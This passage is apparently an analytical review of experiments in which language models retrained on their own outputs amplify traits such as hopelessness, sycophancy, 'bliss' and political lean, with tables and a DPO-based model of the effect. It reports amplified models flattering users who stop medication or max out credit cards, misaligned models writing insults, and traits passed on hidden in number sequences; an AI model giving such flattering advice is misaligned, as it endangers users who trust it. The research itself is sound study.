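Chance may explain why small samples produced most of the growth. Suppose 30 per cent of a model's replies show a trait, and each new model exactly reproduces the share in its training sample. After six cycles, the share will typically have moved about 20 percentage points up or down if each sample contains 30 replies, but less than 4 points if it contains 1,000. A 15-point rise would be unremarkable with 30 replies per sample but very unlikely with 1,000.

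The frequent decay probably comes from restarting each cycle with the initial model, which had to learn the trait again. Chance does not explain the decay, because it leaves the average over many runs unchanged. The argument that copying preserves rates on average assumes that a model trains on samples from its own current weights, which was not the case here. If the model moves 90 per cent of the way from its original rate to the rate in the samples each cycle, about half of the seeded increase remains after six cycles, compared with 94 per cent if it moves 99 per cent of the way.

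*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline over ten generations. The researchers taught three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, had them write number sequences, and trained fresh copies of the original model on the numbers alone. Training on a model's numbers can pass on its preferences, even though the numbers contain no reference to those preferences. When asked to choose an animal, the first models named owls every time. Models named owls 56 per cent of the time after one generation of training on numbers and 21 per cent after ten. These rates may not be typical, because the researchers picked two of the three starting models for producing an unusually large share of usable number sequences.

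Political lean has behaved less predictably. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and Zhang (2025) found that GPT-2, an early language model, moved steadily to the right as it was repeatedly trained on its own political text. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (Kovač, Perez and colleagues, 2025), each generation started from a fresh model and trained on a mix of generated and human posts. The models' initial lean grew, shrank or reversed depending on the political lean of the human posts. Outside data can therefore determine the direction of change even when nobody selects among the model's outputs.

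### Growth that rarely repeated

Roe and colleagues reran several supervised configurations ten times each with new random seeds. They kept the original seeded model in half of the reruns and also retrained it in the other half.

| Trait | Amplified with the same seeded model | Amplified with a retrained seeded model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | 36 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
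| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Luck | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| NVIDIA pessimism | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| All | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

The second column partly reflects how hard it was to seed a trait consistently. For hopelessness, increasing the number of seed examples from 14 to 16 moved the model from the 5-point threshold to the 40-point threshold, and two more examples moved it past 80. A seeded model retrained on the same number of examples often failed to pick up the trait at all, so there was nothing to amplify.

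Sampling noise is a poor explanation for the increase in hopelessness, because it should not raise hopelessness in most runs from the same seeded model. The amplified replies may have been easier to copy than ordinary advice. They soon collapsed into phrases such as "I'm sorry, I'm sorry", which a model can learn from very few examples.

Sycophancy also grew in a few supervised runs. The initial models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, scored about 23 and 20 on the sycophancy questions, nearly all of which describe a bad plan, such as replacing surgery with essential oils. Qwen's score rose strongly with 18 or 26 seed examples, and Llama's stayed high through the sixth cycle with 16 or 18. The amplified models praised users for stopping their medication or maxing out their credit cards, and never advised against it. Because sycophancy varies a lot between kinds of conversation,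 these scores are weak evidence of how the models would respond to sensible plans.

### Restarting and continuing

Preference training that continued from the latest model amplified traits across a wide range of settings. Bliss grew strongly, luck grew in many configurations, misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment barely grew. The growth mostly disappeared when Roe and colleagues restarted each cycle from the initial model. In a post summarising the work, they also list sycophancy among the amplified traits, but the paper's preference experiments cover only the other four.

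Unlike the copying experiments, the main preference experiments select between replies and continue from the latest model. Further runs help separate the effects of these two differences.

| Training signal | Restart from the initial model | Continue from the latest model |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Mostly steady or falling, with rare growth | No clear growth from documents; hopelessness grew about as often as with restarts |
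| Preference for newer replies | Almost no growth | Reliable growth |

Neither ingredient alone produced reliable growth. Continued copying (the lower left of the table) is also the closest test of the argument that copying preserves rates, and the document runs there are consistent with it.

Restarting can also separate the effects of the data from gradual changes in the weights, and Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) restarted every generation for this reason in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*. They compared keeping all of the training text, keeping a random 70 per cent, and keeping the 70 per cent that scored best on tests of whether a reader could recover its content. Only the third method preserved a systematic link between sentence structure and meaning over ten generations. Discarding text at random doesn't count as selection here, because it doesn't favour any kind of text.

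Roe and colleagues call restarting an unrealistic safeguard for companies, which would have to give up the cumulative improvements from earlier rounds.

### How preference training moves the threshold

Suppose that, on one prompt, the latest model shows a trait with probability p and the initial model with probability q. A pair favours the trait if the chosen reply shows it and the rejected reply doesn't, which has probability p(1 − q). The opposite has probability q(1 − p). The difference is

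p(1 − q) − q(1 − p) = p − q.

The pairs therefore favour the trait on balance whenever the latest model shows it more often than the initial model does, even if both rates are far below half.

With unlimited pairs and training all the way to the optimum, the DPO loss gives

π_new(y | x) ∝ π_start(y | x) · (π_latest(y | x) / π_initial(y | x))^(1/β),

where π_start is the model at the beginning of the cycle and β again controls how strongly training resists change. In the main experiments, each cycle made one pass over at most 160 pairs, which would fall well short of this optimum. A smaller exponent, s, can stand in for the incomplete training. If replies with the trait count as one response and replies without it as another, let g be the gap in log-odds between the latest and initial models. One cycle then gives

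- new gap = (1 + s) · g when training continues from the latest model;
- new gap = s · g when it restarts from the initial model.

Continuing widens the gap however small the step, but restarting from the initial model widens it only if s is above 1, meaning one cycle takes the initial model past the previous model. The table uses s = 0.5 and tracks a trait that the initial model shows 2 per cent of the time and the seeded model 10 per cent.

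| Training | Seeded model | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training, continued | 10% | 21% | 48% | 86% |
| Preference training, restarted | 10% | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| Ideal copying | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Sharpening (power update, a = 2) | 10% | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

If the initial model's rate were one half, its log-odds would be zero, and the continued update would equal a power update with a = 1 + s. Continued preference training therefore resembles sharpening, except that the threshold is the initial model's rate on that prompt instead of one half. A trait at 10 per cent can grow to near certainty if the initial model's rate was lower, and a trait at 80 per cent will shrink if the initial model's rate was 90 per cent.

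This fits the early cycles of the preference runs, where the bliss and luck scores started close to the initial model's and then climbed, in some runs to an extreme. It also suggests why one restarted configuration, with a larger dataset and a constant learning rate, did show some growth, since both changes increase s. The fit is imperfect, because an s above 1 would keep widening the gap, but the score stopped rising after the second cycle.

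Chance also had more influence when Roe and colleagues took the rejected replies from the model two cycles back instead of the initial model. This version of training pushes the model further in whichever direction it has just moved, so it reinforces small recent increases in a trait.

### What growth did to the writing

In most cases, coherence fell as the trait grew. One model with the lucky persona eventually produced little except strings of clover and sparkle emojis, and GPT-4o-mini gave them roughly the maximum score for luck. The amplified misaligned models wrote short, repetitive insults. In these cases, a higher trait score does not mean that a working assistant acquired a stronger character.

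Continued preference training did less damage. Coherence scores mostly stayed high, although average sentence length fell sharply by the fourth cycle in the example Roe and colleagues examined closely. A blissful model told a user with panic symptoms, "You aren't the storm. You're the shore." The sycophantic models from the supervised runs also stayed fluent, which is worrying because fluent praise for a dangerous plan is harder to spot than a page of emojis.

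Roe and colleagues see the loss of coherence as a partial natural safeguard, since developers are unlikely to release a model that writes this way. The GPT-2 experiments suggest that this safeguard may not always apply. Wang and colleagues found that the political shift persisted even when they limited the general decline in the model's output, and that largely separate groups of neurons accounted for the two changes.

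The branching factor, which estimates how many plausible next tokens a model has at each step on average, is further evidence against reading the preference results as ordinary sharpening. Sharpening should lower it, but in the luck experiment it rose in every run where the trait grew, then dropped sharply in the three runs that also lost much of their coherence. The rise is what one would expect if a rare way of talking was becoming common alongside the usual one, instead of the usual one taking over.

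### What an average over twelve questions can hide

The copying runs were not a strong test of the local-majority rule, because copying doesn't inherently favor the majority. The preference runs involve selection, but the relevant comparison is with the initial model. So even detailed results would be better evidence of when selection occurs than of whether local majorities win.

The published scores are also too coarse to reveal changes on individual questions. Suppose a trait appears in 70 per cent of replies to six of the questions and 30 per cent of replies to the other six. If sharpening took the first six to 100 per cent and the others to zero, the average would stay at 50 per cent, and Roe and colleagues would record the trait as unchanged. On their scale, one question going from the lowest score to the highest would raise the average by only about 8 points, well below the threshold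 for amplification, though two such questions would be enough to pass it.

An average trait score also combines how strong a trait is with how often it appears. An average of 50 could mean that every reply is mildly superstitious, or that half are extremely superstitious and the rest not at all. Sharpening would affect these two cases very differently.

Vo and colleagues counted how many of their 20 prompts drew at least one mention of an owl in three attempts. Between the first and tenth generations, the counts in the three chains fell from 16, 15 and 18 to 6, 7 and 9. Over the same period, the top three prompts' share of all mentions rose from 26–28 per cent to 47–64 per cent. Some concentration is inevitable when mentions become rare, so the researchers simulated a decline in which every prompt lost the same proportion. Fifteen of 18 comparisons fell within the simulated range for concentration,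 and the other three were above it. With only three replies per prompt, this is at most a hint that the trait lasted longer on prompts where it was strong at the start.

Context mattered much more. The tenth-generation models named owls in 38 of 180 replies under the default system prompt (the background instruction used in training), but in none of 180 when that prompt was blank. The preference was still present in the models' internal activations. Kovač and colleagues likewise found that human data from one kind of website mainly affected text written in that style. An average over contexts or styles could miss these changes.

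A reanalysis of the seven personas would need the initial model, the seeded model and the model from each later cycle. Researchers would draw perhaps 100 replies from each model to every question, classify each reply as showing the trait or not, and compare how the trait's rate changes on each question. Sharpening would raise rates above one half and lower rates below it. If the preference calculation is right, the trait should grow wherever the seeded model shows it more often than the initial model, even where its rate starts well below one half. Copying with restarts should pull every rate back towards the initial model's.

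The starting rates should come from a separate set of replies. Otherwise, if a question happened to draw several superstitious replies in the first sample, its rate would seem to fall afterwards even if the model had not changed. Twelve questions are also very few, so the analysis should include the open-ended prompts used in training.

The paper reports only averages, not scores for individual questions, and comes with no code or model outputs. Roe and colleagues could do the first part if they kept the grades behind each average, but measuring frequencies would require the replies themselves or new samples from saved models. Other researchers would have to repeat the training. They could start with continued preference training, where growth recurred across many settings on a model with only 4 billion parameters. The rare cases of growth under supervised copying would be much harder to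 study, since only one of 170 runs reproduced it from a newly seeded model.
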